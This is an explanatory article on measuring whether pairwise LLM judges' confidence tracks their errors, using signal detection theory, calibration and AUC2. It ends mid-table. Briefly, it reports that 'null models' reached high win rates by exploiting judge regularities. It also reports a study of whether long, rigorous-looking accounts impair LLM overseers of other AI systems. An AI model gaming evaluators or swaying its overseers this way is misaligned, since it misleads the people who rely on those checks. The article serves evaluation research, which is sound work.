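# Measuring whether AI judges know when their pairwise verdicts are wrong

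## What a pairwise AI judge decides, and what its confidence adds

A pairwise AI judge is a model that reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the one it rates higher. AI developers rely on such judges because human comparisons are slow and expensive. A judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time makes about 200 mistakes in 1,000 comparisons, but we can't tell from the 80% figure which verdicts are wrong. To decide which ones to distrust, we need a signal that varies from one verdict to the next.

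Many AI judges give a probability or a rating alongside the verdict, and others produce numbers from which a user can calculate one. These are all called confidence. Confidence is useful for finding mistakes only if it tends to be lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones. This difference is distinct from how often the judge is right and how confident it is overall, and most of the difficulty in measuring it is separating it from both.

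### Judges, reward models and their uses

An LLM judge is an ordinary large language model prompted to compare two answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the judge sees a newspaper article and two summaries of it, A and B, and returns the letter of the summary it prefers and a preference strength of 1 (slight), 2 (clear) or 3 (decisive). A reward model is instead a network trained, usually on human comparisons, to score a single answer. The higher-scoring answer wins, and the gap between the two scores (the reward margin) can serve as confidence.

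What counts as "the same judge" is narrower than it sounds. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge by its model weights, prompt template, grading instructions, decoding settings, output parser and serving software together, so that a change in any of them makes a new judge. One of their comparisons illustrates the point. A version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 94% of the time when two answers differed by a single requirement. Under stricter instructions that fell to 50%, because the missing verdicts had become ties. (Usami and colleagues did not randomise this comparison, so the size of the drop is rough.)

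Leaderboards use the verdicts to rank models. Training pipelines use them as rewards, so that a model becomes more likely to write whatever the judge prefers. Developers also use them to choose among many answers that a model has written to one prompt. Systematic mistakes are especially harmful in all three uses. For example, Usami and colleagues cite earlier work where "null models", which make no real attempt at the question, reached high win rates by exploiting regularities in the judges.

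Judges can also supervise other AI systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies LLM overseers that accept or reject another system's recommendation, and it compares two hypotheses about how a long, rigorous-looking account of the work might affect them. The account might make it harder for the overseer to tell flawed recommendations from sound ones, or it might only make the overseer more likely to reject both kinds. Either effect could lower accuracy, but the two would need different fixes. Signal detection theory provides a way to distinguish them.

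### Evidence on a line

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes signal detection theory as a framework for decisions based on noisy and imperfect evidence. Landy, in a handbook chapter with the same title, introduces it with the example of someone on a foggy street at night who hears what might be footsteps and half sees a shape. On this account, the brain combines the sounds and outlines into a single number, which tends to be large if a person is there and small if nobody is. But the number varies from one occasion to the next even when the street does not change, so the observer is sometimes wrong.

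For a pairwise judge, the two states of the world are "first answer better" and "second answer better". The theory reduces everything the judge takes from a pair to a point on a line, where points further to the right favour the first answer more strongly. Pairs whose first answer is better (first-better pairs) produce points that cluster around one value. Second-better pairs produce points that cluster around a lower value, and the two clusters overlap. In the basic version of the theory, both clusters follow a normal curve with the same spread. The judge chooses "first" if the point is to the right of a cut on the line, called the criterion, and "second" if it is to the left. The verdict is wrong when a first-better pair's point falls to the left of the criterion or a second-better pair's point falls to the right.

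Using the theory doesn't require believing that a language model contains such a line. Cacioli (2026), who applied the theory to factual question answering in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, calls the mapping functional, not literal. It is meant to split performance into two parts that need different fixes.

Two rates are enough to locate everything. A hit is a case where the judge picks the first answer and the first answer is better. A false alarm is a case where the judge picks the first answer and the second is better. (Letting "first" play the part of "yes" is arbitrary.) Write z(p) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. Then, as Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, write it for language models:

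d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate determines the cut's distance from the centre of the first-better cluster, and the false-alarm rate determines its distance from the centre of the second-better cluster. Together they give d' ("d-prime"), the gap between the two centres in standard deviations. d' measures the judge's type-1 sensitivity, which is how well it tells first-better pairs from second-better ones. The criterion c is the distance of the cut from the midpoint between the centres. The judge picks the first answer too readily if c is negative and the second too readily if c is positive.

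An invented set of 1,000 comparisons illustrates the formulas. The first answer is better in 500 comparisons, and the second is better in the other 500. An unbiased judge gets 400 of each kind right. A judge that favors the first answer gets 450 right when the first answer is better, but only 350 when the second is better.

| | Unbiased judge | Leaning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right on first-better pairs | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
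| Right on second-better pairs | 400 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| d' | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| c | 0 | −0.38 |

These judges are equally accurate. The leaning judge is slightly better at telling good answers from bad, but it loses that advantage by picking the first slot too often. If its cutoff were at the midpoint, it would get about 817 pairs right. Similarly, radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which alarmed the profession until it emerged that this was partly because they were using different criteria (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

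A lean is sometimes justified. Landy derives the best place for the cut from how common each state of the world is and how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the leaning judge's c = −0.38 would be best when the first slot held the better answer in about two thirds of pairs. If the two slots held it equally often, the lean would only add errors.

Both formulas assume normal curves with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d' is free of bias only if that assumption holds. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions of Cacioli's question-answering data. Equal spread is easier to justify in pairwise judging, because showing the same pair in the other order turns a first-better pair into a second-better one. If swapping the answers changes only the sign of the evidence, the two clusters are mirror images and must have the same spread.

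### Position bias as a criterion

Stanislaw and Todorov say that choosing between two alternatives involves no criterion only if the subject does not favour either one in advance. Textbooks often leave out this condition. AI judges regularly break it by favouring one slot, which is called position bias. In the terms above, position bias is a value of c other than zero.

The usual test shows each pair to the judge in both orders. Suppose again that swapping the answers changes only the sign of the evidence. The leaning judge then picks the first slot both times whenever the evidence lies within 0.38 of the midpoint, which happens for 200 of the 1,000 pairs (90% minus 70%). Real judges can do much worse. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, with no option to call a tie. The judges chose the same slot both times in between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53%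 (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. On the same assumption, a judge would need a shift of at least 0.7 standard deviations to reach 53%. These comparisons were hard because the researchers had equalised the summaries' lengths, and few differences remained between them.

The direction of a judge's lean could change with the page layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, and moving the article from below the summaries to above them reversed the lean of three of the four judges. Instructions can also move a criterion. Servajean and Servajean gave models three simple two-way classification tasks and warned them that one of the two responses carried a high risk. GPT-5's criterion was then more than 0.6 from neutral in the cautious direction in every task, whichever response the warning named. Its d' also changed in some conditions,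 by as much as 41%, so sensitivity and criterion are less separate in practice than in theory.

A flip rate can overstate the criterion, because noise also produces flips. The direction of the flips helps distinguish the two. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports counts for three judges on a set of machine-written summaries. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave conflicting verdicts across the two orders in 908 comparisons. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in only one, which shows a criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 conflicts, 68 towards the second slot and 38 towards the first, which looks more like a slight lean plus a fair amount of noise.

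When neither answer is better, the criterion may be almost all that determines the verdict. Usami and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements. The judge could call a tie, and had done so on all 40 pairs of identical non-blank texts. On these 60 pairs it always chose a winner, and in 58 of them it chose the same position after the answers were swapped.

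*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes position bias as strongest where the gap in quality is small. The line-and-cut picture predicts this, since moving the cut a little changes only the verdicts whose evidence was near it. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, predicts the winner from a strength assigned to each item. Some versions similarly account for position bias by adding a term for display order, as *DIAL* (2026) notes.

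Zarei and colleagues found that the similarity of the two answers does little to identify the pairs whose verdicts are vulnerable to flipping. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, pairs that flipped averaged 0.876 and stable pairs averaged 0.868. The judge's own confidence is a more promising way to identify vulnerable pairs.

The values of d' here are not divided by √2, although some published values for two-alternative tasks are, to make them comparable with tasks that present one item at a time. The division assumes that each answer separately gives the judge a noisy impression of its quality. A comparison uses the difference between two impressions, so the noise grows by a factor of √2. But exchanging the better and the worse answer moves that difference by twice the quality gap, so the d' of the comparison is 2/√2 = √2 times the d' for single answers. Dividing by √2 recovers the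 single-answer figure and turns 1.68 into 1.19. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the predicted advantage for comparisons sometimes fails to appear in discrimination tasks, so the conversion is not entirely safe. The criterion needs no conversion, according to the standard textbook by Macmillan and Creelman, which Gallun quotes in the mailing-list post *Question about criterion in 2AFC designs*. Whether d' is divided does not affect M-ratio, the usual measure of how efficiently confidence uses the available evidence, because M-ratio is one d' over another and the √2 cancels.

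### Adding confidence

Suppose the unbiased judge marks each verdict as high or low confidence. It gives high confidence to 560 of its 800 right verdicts and to 80 of its 200 wrong ones.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Wrong verdicts | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The counts split evenly between first-better and second-better pairs. In each group, 280 of the 400 right verdicts and 40 of the 100 wrong ones have high confidence.

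This helps somewhat in deciding which verdicts to distrust. Of the high-confidence verdicts, 87.5% are right, against 66.7% of the rest. A cascade, meaning a pipeline that accepts the confident verdicts and passes the others to a stronger judge or a person, would send on 360 verdicts, including 120 of the 200 mistakes and 240 verdicts that were right. The other 80 mistakes are high-confidence, so they would go through unchecked, and nothing in the judge's output distinguishes them from the 560 correct verdicts accepted with them. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) lists other practices that depend on informative confidence, such as abstaining when confidence is low and giving more weight to the more confident model in a group.

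The earlier table covers the type-1 question "Which answer is better?", which is about the world, and d' and c describe how the judge answers it. This table covers the type-2 question "Is this verdict right?", which is about the judge's own performance. Its rows are right and wrong verdicts, whichever answer was better. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right verdicts with high confidence, here 560/800 = 0.70, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts with high confidence, here 80/200 = 0.40. Position bias belongs to the type-1 question, so a judge can strongly favour one slot and still attach low confidence to the verdicts it got wrong because of that bias.

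In signal detection theory, confidence carries information about mistakes because it is based on the same evidence as the verdict, and it rises as that evidence gets further from the cut. With d' at 1.68 and an unbiased cut, a verdict is right about 70% of the time when the evidence lies half a standard deviation from the midpoint, and about 93% of the time when it lies one and a half standard deviations away. An ideal judge would report exactly this probability of being right as its confidence. A real judge may report it with extra noise, or report something else.

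*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the standard way to separate three properties of confidence that are easily confused. Two of these are type-2 sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and metacognitive bias, which is the general tendency to report high or low confidence whether or not the verdict is right. A judge could have the same 800 right and 200 wrong verdicts as the judge in the table, but assign its 640 high ratings at random. On average, 512 would go to right verdicts and 128 to wrong ones, which is 64% of each. This judge would be as confident overall as the one in the table, but its confidence wouldn't help tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

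Sensitivity can also be perfect when the stated confidence is badly off. Servajean and Servajean describe someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct response and 99% on every wrong one. The difference identifies every mistake, but a reader who took the 99% literally would be badly misled. Measuring calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of right verdicts, reveals this problem. AUC2 does not, because it depends only on how confidence ranks right verdicts against wrong ones.

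Metacognitive efficiency is a judge's type-2 sensitivity relative to what its type-1 sensitivity makes possible. This adjustment is needed because a weaker judge will usually have less informative confidence, even if it makes full use of its evidence. In the extreme case, a judge with d' = 0 is guessing and is right only by chance. No confidence signal drawn from the same evidence could distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so its type-2 sensitivity would be zero.

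Fleming and Lau apply the point to Kruger and Dunning's finding that the worst performers on a test also misjudge themselves the most. Unskilled people may have a separate defect in self-assessment, or poor performance may by itself make their self-assessment noisy. We can distinguish these explanations with a confidence rating on every trial, but not with one overall self-rating per person. The same is true for AI judges. The standard measure is meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the observed confidence data.

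### In what sense a judge "knows"

In this literature, a judge is said to know when its verdict is wrong if its confidence runs lower on wrong verdicts. Servajean and Servajean call their approach strictly instrumental and take no position on whether language models really monitor themselves or only mimic people. Either way, how well a model's confidence tracks its errors doesn't show whether it has experiences. Fleming and Lau urge caution about this inference even with human subjects. A person who vividly hallucinates a target will report it wrongly and with high confidence, so the confidence is a poor guide to the truth even though the experience is real.

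Even in the functional sense, a judge may know less about its own errors than it appears to. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* analysed yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 leading models on six benchmarks. The relationship between confidence and performance collapsed once the items on which all the models agreed were removed. The models' confidence seemed to reflect things they had in common, such as which questions are hard for everybody, and very little about what each model could do. The study covered models' assessments of their own capabilities on benchmark questions, not their verdicts on pairs of answers, so it only suggests that judges may have the same problem. If a judge had only learned which pairs are hard, its confidence would still help someone choose which 200 verdicts to check, but it would be much less useful for deciding which of two disagreeing judges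 to believe.

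## Two common measures: calibration and the ranking of errors

In the running example, 87.5% of the 640 high-confidence verdicts are right, as are 66.7% of the 360 low-confidence ones. If "high" means 95% and "low" means 80%, the judge overstates its accuracy at both levels, but its high-confidence verdicts are still right more often. Calibration measures capture the overstatement, and AUC2 captures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

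### Why the number itself matters

Suppose a person can check any verdict at a cost of 1, and each unchecked mistake costs 10. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. A user who applies this rule to the example accepts the 640 high-confidence verdicts, because the judge's confidence implies a 5% chance of error for each. But 80 of them are wrong, which costs 800, and checking the other 360 brings the total to 1,160. Taking the confidence at face value therefore costs 160 more than checking all 1,000 verdicts, even though the confidence did separate better verdicts from worse ones.

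Overconfidence can also harm training. A developer can turn verdicts into soft labels, such as "the first answer is better with probability 0.95" instead of just "the first answer is better", and train a reward model on them. If the true probability is 0.875, the reward model learns too strong a preference. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) add in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that calibrated confidence lets developers give less weight to uncertain judgements in training, which reduces the harm from noisy labels.

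Human readers depend on the number even more, because they rarely have the judge's track record. A calibrated confidence of 95% means the same thing for any judge and task, but an AUC2 of 0.65 doesn't help anyone decide what to do with a particular verdict.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, typically ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

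ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. In the running example:

ECE = 0.64 × |0.875 − 0.95| + 0.36 × |0.667 − 0.80| = 0.048 + 0.048 = 0.096

The judge is overconfident in both groups, so the ECE equals the gap between its average confidence (89.6%) and its accuracy (80%). If a judge is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives readers a way to check published figures.

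ECE depends on the choice of bins, since overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same bin can cancel. For this reason Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To calculate it, sort the verdicts by confidence and keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence. The statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest values that the total reaches. (Their version gives confident verdicts more weight, because those are the ones a user would keep.)

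The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A right verdict at 95% contributes 0.0025 and a wrong one contributes 0.9025, so confident errors dominate. The running example scores 0.160. When all the verdicts in a group share one stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

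Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right verdicts. Despite the name, lower is better. In the example it is 0.64 × 0.075² + 0.36 × 0.133² = 0.010. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right verdicts and the judge's overall accuracy. It is also 0.010 here, because each group's share of right verdicts (87.5% and 66.7%) happens to be as far from the overall accuracy of 80% as from the group's stated confidence (95% and 80%). Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.160 here and does not depend on confidence.

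So reliability and resolution cancel in the example, and the judge would have scored the same 0.160 by stating 80% every time. If its two confidence levels were 87.5% and 66.7% instead, reliability would fall to zero and the score to 0.150. Unless the judge divided the verdicts differently, its confidence could improve the score by at most this 0.010 over stating 80% every time.

### How well calibrated are AI judges?

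*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions where one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. In the main experiment, each model stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with its verdict. ECE ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B, which was right 77% of the time, to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo, which was right 20% of the time. GPT-4o was right about half the time and had an ECE of 0.39.

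These figures may be unreliable because four models scored below the 50% that guessing would get on a two-way choice. Mistral-Nemo got 20%, and three others got between 27% and 42%. Tian and colleagues don't explain why. If scoring or formatting problems caused some of these failures, they inflated the calibration errors too.

The other reason is that ECE added little information beyond accuracy here. Accuracy plus ECE lies between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 models, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. Most models seem to have stated roughly the same confidence, so those that were wrong more often had a worse ECE.

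Tian and colleagues also object to ECE as a measure. Users mostly act on very high or very low confidence, they argue, and ECE doesn't focus on those regions. Their alternative, the TH-Score, uses only verdicts within 10 points of either end of the confidence scale:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × coverage

Accuracy here is the share of these verdicts that are right, and coverage is the percentage of all verdicts that they make up. In the running example only the 95% verdicts qualify, so the score is (e^0.375 − 1) × 64 = 29.1. But a judge with the same 800 right verdicts that stated 95% on all 1,000 would score (e^0.3 − 1) × 100 = 35.0. This judge has a worse ECE (0.15) and its confidence doesn't distinguish between verdicts at all, yet its TH-Score is higher. The TH-Score seems more useful as a rough measure of how much good output a fixed cutoff lets through than as a measure of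 calibration. (The published scores are about half what the formula gives, and two of the tables attach some of them to different models, so the ranking of individual judges is also unreliable.)

The same team tried to improve calibration by having one model read the verdicts and arguments of several others before deciding. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.06. Accuracy plus ECE rose from 89% to 93%, so ECE probably fell because the judge was right more often, not because it stated lower confidence.

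In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found much smaller calibration errors than Tian and colleagues did, on what appear to be the same 350 pairs. They asked each judge for a verdict and a probability for both labels, with no explanation. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.14, compared with 0.26 in the earlier study, and GPT-4.1 mini had 0.14, compared with 0.33. Both models were also 8 to 9 percentage points more accurate in the newer study. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each had an ECE of 0.02. Judges can therefore avoid severe overconfidence on this benchmark, and their calibration error depends partly on how researchers prompt and score them.

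The Brier scores from this study show how strongly accuracy can affect that measure. The study mainly examines JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each label and no text. On JudgeBench, JEV's Brier score is 0.149 and GPT-6 Astra's is 0.048, where lower is better. (These are half the published figures, which add up the errors on both labels.) JEV was right on 78.6% of the pairs and GPT-6 on 93.1%. If each model had given its own accuracy as its confidence on every pair, they would have scored 0.168 and 0.064. Their actual scores are better than that by 0.020 and 0.017, so nearly all the difference between the two models' scores comes from accuracy.

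### Repairing calibration

A developer with some labelled verdicts can adjust a judge's stated probabilities. The simplest popular method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 2, the 80% in the running example becomes 66.7%, which is right, but the 95% becomes 81.3%, which is too low. ECE falls from 0.096 to 0.039, but no single T gets both groups right.

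Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for JEV on each of three tasks and tested each one on new items. They scored the results by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), where lower is better.

| Task | Items used for fitting | T | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
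| HaluEval | 32 | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

RewardBench is an easier set of pairs than JudgeBench and covers chat, safety and reasoning. In HaluEval, the judge checks single answers against supplied evidence. Temperature scaling improved calibration a lot on HaluEval, where wrong labels account for some of JEV's apparent overconfidence, but worsened it on the other two tasks. Some of the fitted temperatures would raise JEV's confidence, while others would lower it. The small samples are the likely cause. At its usual error rate, JEV would misjudge only about five of the 64 RewardBench pairs.

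Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple regression that uses a judge's internal activations at the last token to predict whether the verdict is right. They minimised the Brier score on 4,000 training examples from PPE, a dataset that contains human preferences and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. On the held-out correctness pairs, the stated confidence of six judges had ECEs between 0.07 and 0.21, while the probes had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.08. The probes also usually did better than confidence based on ten repeated samples, with about a tenth of the computation.

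The gains carried over to JudgeBench, but on RewardBench all six probes had a worse ECE than the judges' stated confidence. The clearest case is J1 Llama 8B, which was trained specifically for judging. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench. It was right 55% of the time on JudgeBench and 84% on RewardBench, and these figures imply an average stated confidence of a little over 80% on both. Its low ECE on RewardBench doesn't show that it was better at recognizing its errors there, because its usual confidence happened to match its accuracy on the easier benchmark.

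By contrast, the probe for this judge was underconfident. Its ECE on RewardBench was 0.190, so its average confidence was about 65% if it was underconfident throughout. That is close to the judge's accuracy of about 60% on PPE, where the probe was trained. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this suits high-stakes uses. But the probe may have largely learned how accurate the judge was on the probe's training tasks, and kept predicting that accuracy on a new task where the judge did better.

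### Why the ranking of errors matters

A judge that states 90% confidence in every verdict and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.09, much better than the running example's 0.16. But it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, and its confidence doesn't help find any of them.

AUC2 detects this failure. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 if every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence gives no information about mistakes. The judge that always states 90% gets 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

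Real judges can also be well calibrated and poor at ranking. On RewardBench, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had similar ECEs (0.02 and 0.03) and similar accuracy (90.9% and 92.5%). But Li and colleagues report an AUC2 of 0.698 for GPT-4.1 and 0.873 for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's confidence scores separate its correct verdicts from its mistakes much better than GPT-4.1's do.

A developer can often fix poor calibration afterwards, but fixing a poor ranking takes new information about the individual verdicts. Temperature scaling is a monotone correction, meaning it never reverses the order of two confidence values. It can make overstated probabilities accurate, but a right verdict that ranked below a wrong one stays below it. The running example therefore has the same AUC2 before and after any such correction, and no correction can turn a constant 90% into two different numbers.

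Defenders of calibration can reply that correcting the probabilities afterwards takes a lot of work, because it requires labelled verdicts from the task at hand. JEV's temperatures show what can go wrong when there are few of them. Without labels, a ranking shows which verdicts to check first but not when to stop. Which measure matters more therefore depends on the use. A good ranking is enough for someone who has time to check 100 verdicts and wants to catch as many mistakes as possible, but someone who has promised an error rate below 5% also needs calibrated probabilities, or enough labels to set a threshold directly.

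### Building AUC2 from a type-2 ROC curve

The type-2 ROC curve plots the share of right verdicts accepted (the type-2 hit rate) against the share of wrong verdicts accepted (the type-2 false-alarm rate). The first point comes from a confidence threshold so strict that it accepts nothing, and each step down in the threshold adds another point. The running example has only two levels of confidence, so its curve has three points.

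| Accept if confidence is | Type-2 false-alarm rate | Type-2 hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| above 95% | 0 | 0 |
| at least 95% | 80/200 = 0.40 | 560/800 = 0.70 |
| at least 80% | 1 | 1 |

AUC2 is the area under the straight lines joining the points. The triangle up to 0.40 has an area of 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.14. The strip from 0.40 to 1 has an area of 0.60 × (0.70 + 1)/2 = 0.51. AUC2 is therefore 0.14 + 0.51 = 0.65.

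Counting pairs of verdicts gives the same answer. There are 800 × 200 = 160,000 ways to pick one right and one wrong verdict. The right one has more confidence in 560 × 120 = 67,200 of them, the wrong one has more in 240 × 80 = 19,200, and the remaining 73,600 are ties. Counting the ties as half gives (67,200 + 36,800)/160,000 = 0.65. (Li and colleagues treat errors as the thing to detect and score them by low confidence, which produces the same number.)

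In practice, users often care more about accuracy at a given coverage, meaning how often the accepted verdicts are right if the judge decides only a certain share of the cases. A point on the ROC curve and the judge's overall accuracy determine both quantities:

coverage = accuracy × type-2 hit rate + (1 − accuracy) × type-2 false-alarm rate

accuracy of accepted verdicts = accuracy × type-2 hit rate / coverage

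For the running example, coverage is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.64, and 0.56/0.64 = 87.5% of the accepted verdicts are right. For a judge with the same curve but 95% overall accuracy, 97% of the accepted verdicts would be right. Judges with the same AUC2 can therefore have very different error rates on the verdicts they accept.

AUC2 also averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. The table below compares three judges, each with two confidence levels, 800 right and 200 wrong verdicts, and an AUC2 of exactly 0.65.

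| | Running example | Cautious judge | Judge that flags rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, right | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| High confidence, wrong | 80 | 0 | 140 |
| Low confidence, right | 240 | 560 | 0 |
| Low confidence, wrong | 120 | 200 | 60 |
| Accuracy of high-confidence verdicts | 87.5% | 100% | 85.1% |

The cautious judge suits someone who can't tolerate any mistakes among the accepted verdicts and doesn't mind accepting only 240. The judge that flags rarely suits someone with very little time for checking, because all 60 verdicts it flags are wrong. AUC2 doesn't distinguish between these judges, so a study that reports it should also report accuracy at a few levels of coverage.

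### AUC2 for real judges

Li and colleagues give the broadest set of figures. The table lists ten of their fifteen LLM judges in order of accuracy on JudgeBench. Each judge evaluated each pair once.

| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | ECE | AUC2 | JudgeBench accuracy | ECE | AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 0.06 | 0.628 | 64.0% | 0.14 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 0.02 | 0.698 | 71.7% | 0.14 | 0.599 |
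| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.8% | 0.04 | 0.840 | 74.3% | 0.10 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 0.02 | 0.793 | 76.0% | 0.14 | 0.674 |
| JEV | 92.5% | 0.01 | 0.875 | 78.6% | 0.03 | 0.745 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 0.01 | 0.883 | 87.4% | 0.07 | 0.631 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 0.02 | 0.856 | 88.9% | 0.06 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 0.01 | 0.855 | 88.9% | 0.02 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 0.03 | 0.873 | 90.9% | 0.04 | 0.912 |
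| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 0.03 | 0.894 | 93.1% | 0.02 | 0.907 |

The best of these judges rank their own errors well. When GPT-6 Astra is right on one JudgeBench pair and wrong on another, it has about a 91% chance of being more confident in the right verdict. This estimate is based on only 24 errors, so a few odd cases could shift it noticeably.

A high AUC2 does not guarantee few confident errors at a particular threshold. GPT-6 has a slightly higher AUC2 than JEV on RewardBench, but 41% of its errors there have a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 21% of JEV's. At that threshold, 3.5% of GPT-6's accepted verdicts are wrong, versus 2.1% of JEV's. GPT-6's confidence scores rank its verdicts at least as well as JEV's do, but they seem to be higher overall, so GPT-6 needs a stricter cutoff. This difference is metacognitive bias, which AUC2 is designed not to measure.

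JEV's confidence is less informative outside English. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, ran it on 5,166 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. JEV agreed with the human ratings on 74.6% of the pairs and had an AUC2 of 0.682. This was still enough to be useful:

| Accept if confidence is | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted verdicts |
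|---|---|---|
| any value | 100% | 74.6% |
| at least 0.7 | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| at least 0.9 | 53.1% | 84.0% |
| at least 0.95 | 38.2% | 86.7% |

JEV is overconfident on these pairs, since its verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% or more are right less than 95% of the time. But the accuracy of the accepted verdicts rises with each increase in the threshold, so ranking verdicts by confidence does help separate right ones from wrong ones. We can also use the coverage figures to recover points on the ROC curve. At the 0.9 threshold, for example, JEV accepts about 60% of its right verdicts and 34% of its wrong ones. Joining only the points from this table gives an area under the curve of about 0.66, a little below the 0.682 for the full curve. Reducing a fine confidence scale to a few levels turns some correctly ordered comparisons into ties, so judges that report only "high" or "low" are at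 a disadvantage on this measure.

On some material, a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones only about as well as chance. Li and colleagues gave JEV 200 free-form answers with no reference text and asked whether each one contained made-up facts. These were checks of single answers, so the result may not apply to comparisons. JEV was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUC2 was 0.498. GPT-5.4 was right 56% of the time with an average confidence of 0.96, and its AUC2 was 0.510. On the scale used here, both had Brier scores of about 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50%.

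Small open models may have the same problem with pairs. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters choose the more relevant of two passages for a search query. On one of the two datasets, Gemma-3-4B's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.963 when it was wrong. Across all four models and both datasets, the gap between these averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.028. Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a useful sign of reliability.

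The averages alone don't establish this. In Servajean and Servajean's example of 100% and 99% confidence, the ranking is perfect even though the gap is only 0.01. Yu and colleagues don't report AUC2, so small differences near the top of the scale may have been informative.

Their evidence from contradictory verdicts is stronger. The averages leave out the pairs on which a model changed its choice when the passages swapped places, which were 24% to 45% of all pairs. If one passage is more relevant, exactly one of the two verdicts must be wrong. In about three quarters of these cases, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times, so a 0.95 threshold would have accepted both the right verdict and the wrong one.

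The linear probes provide a direct test of whether better calibration brings a better ranking. A probe is not a monotone correction of the judge's stated confidence. It reads different information, so it could in principle reorder the verdicts. Radharapu and colleagues report both measures on JudgeBench:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUC2, stated | AUC2, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
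| Llama 8B | 55% | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
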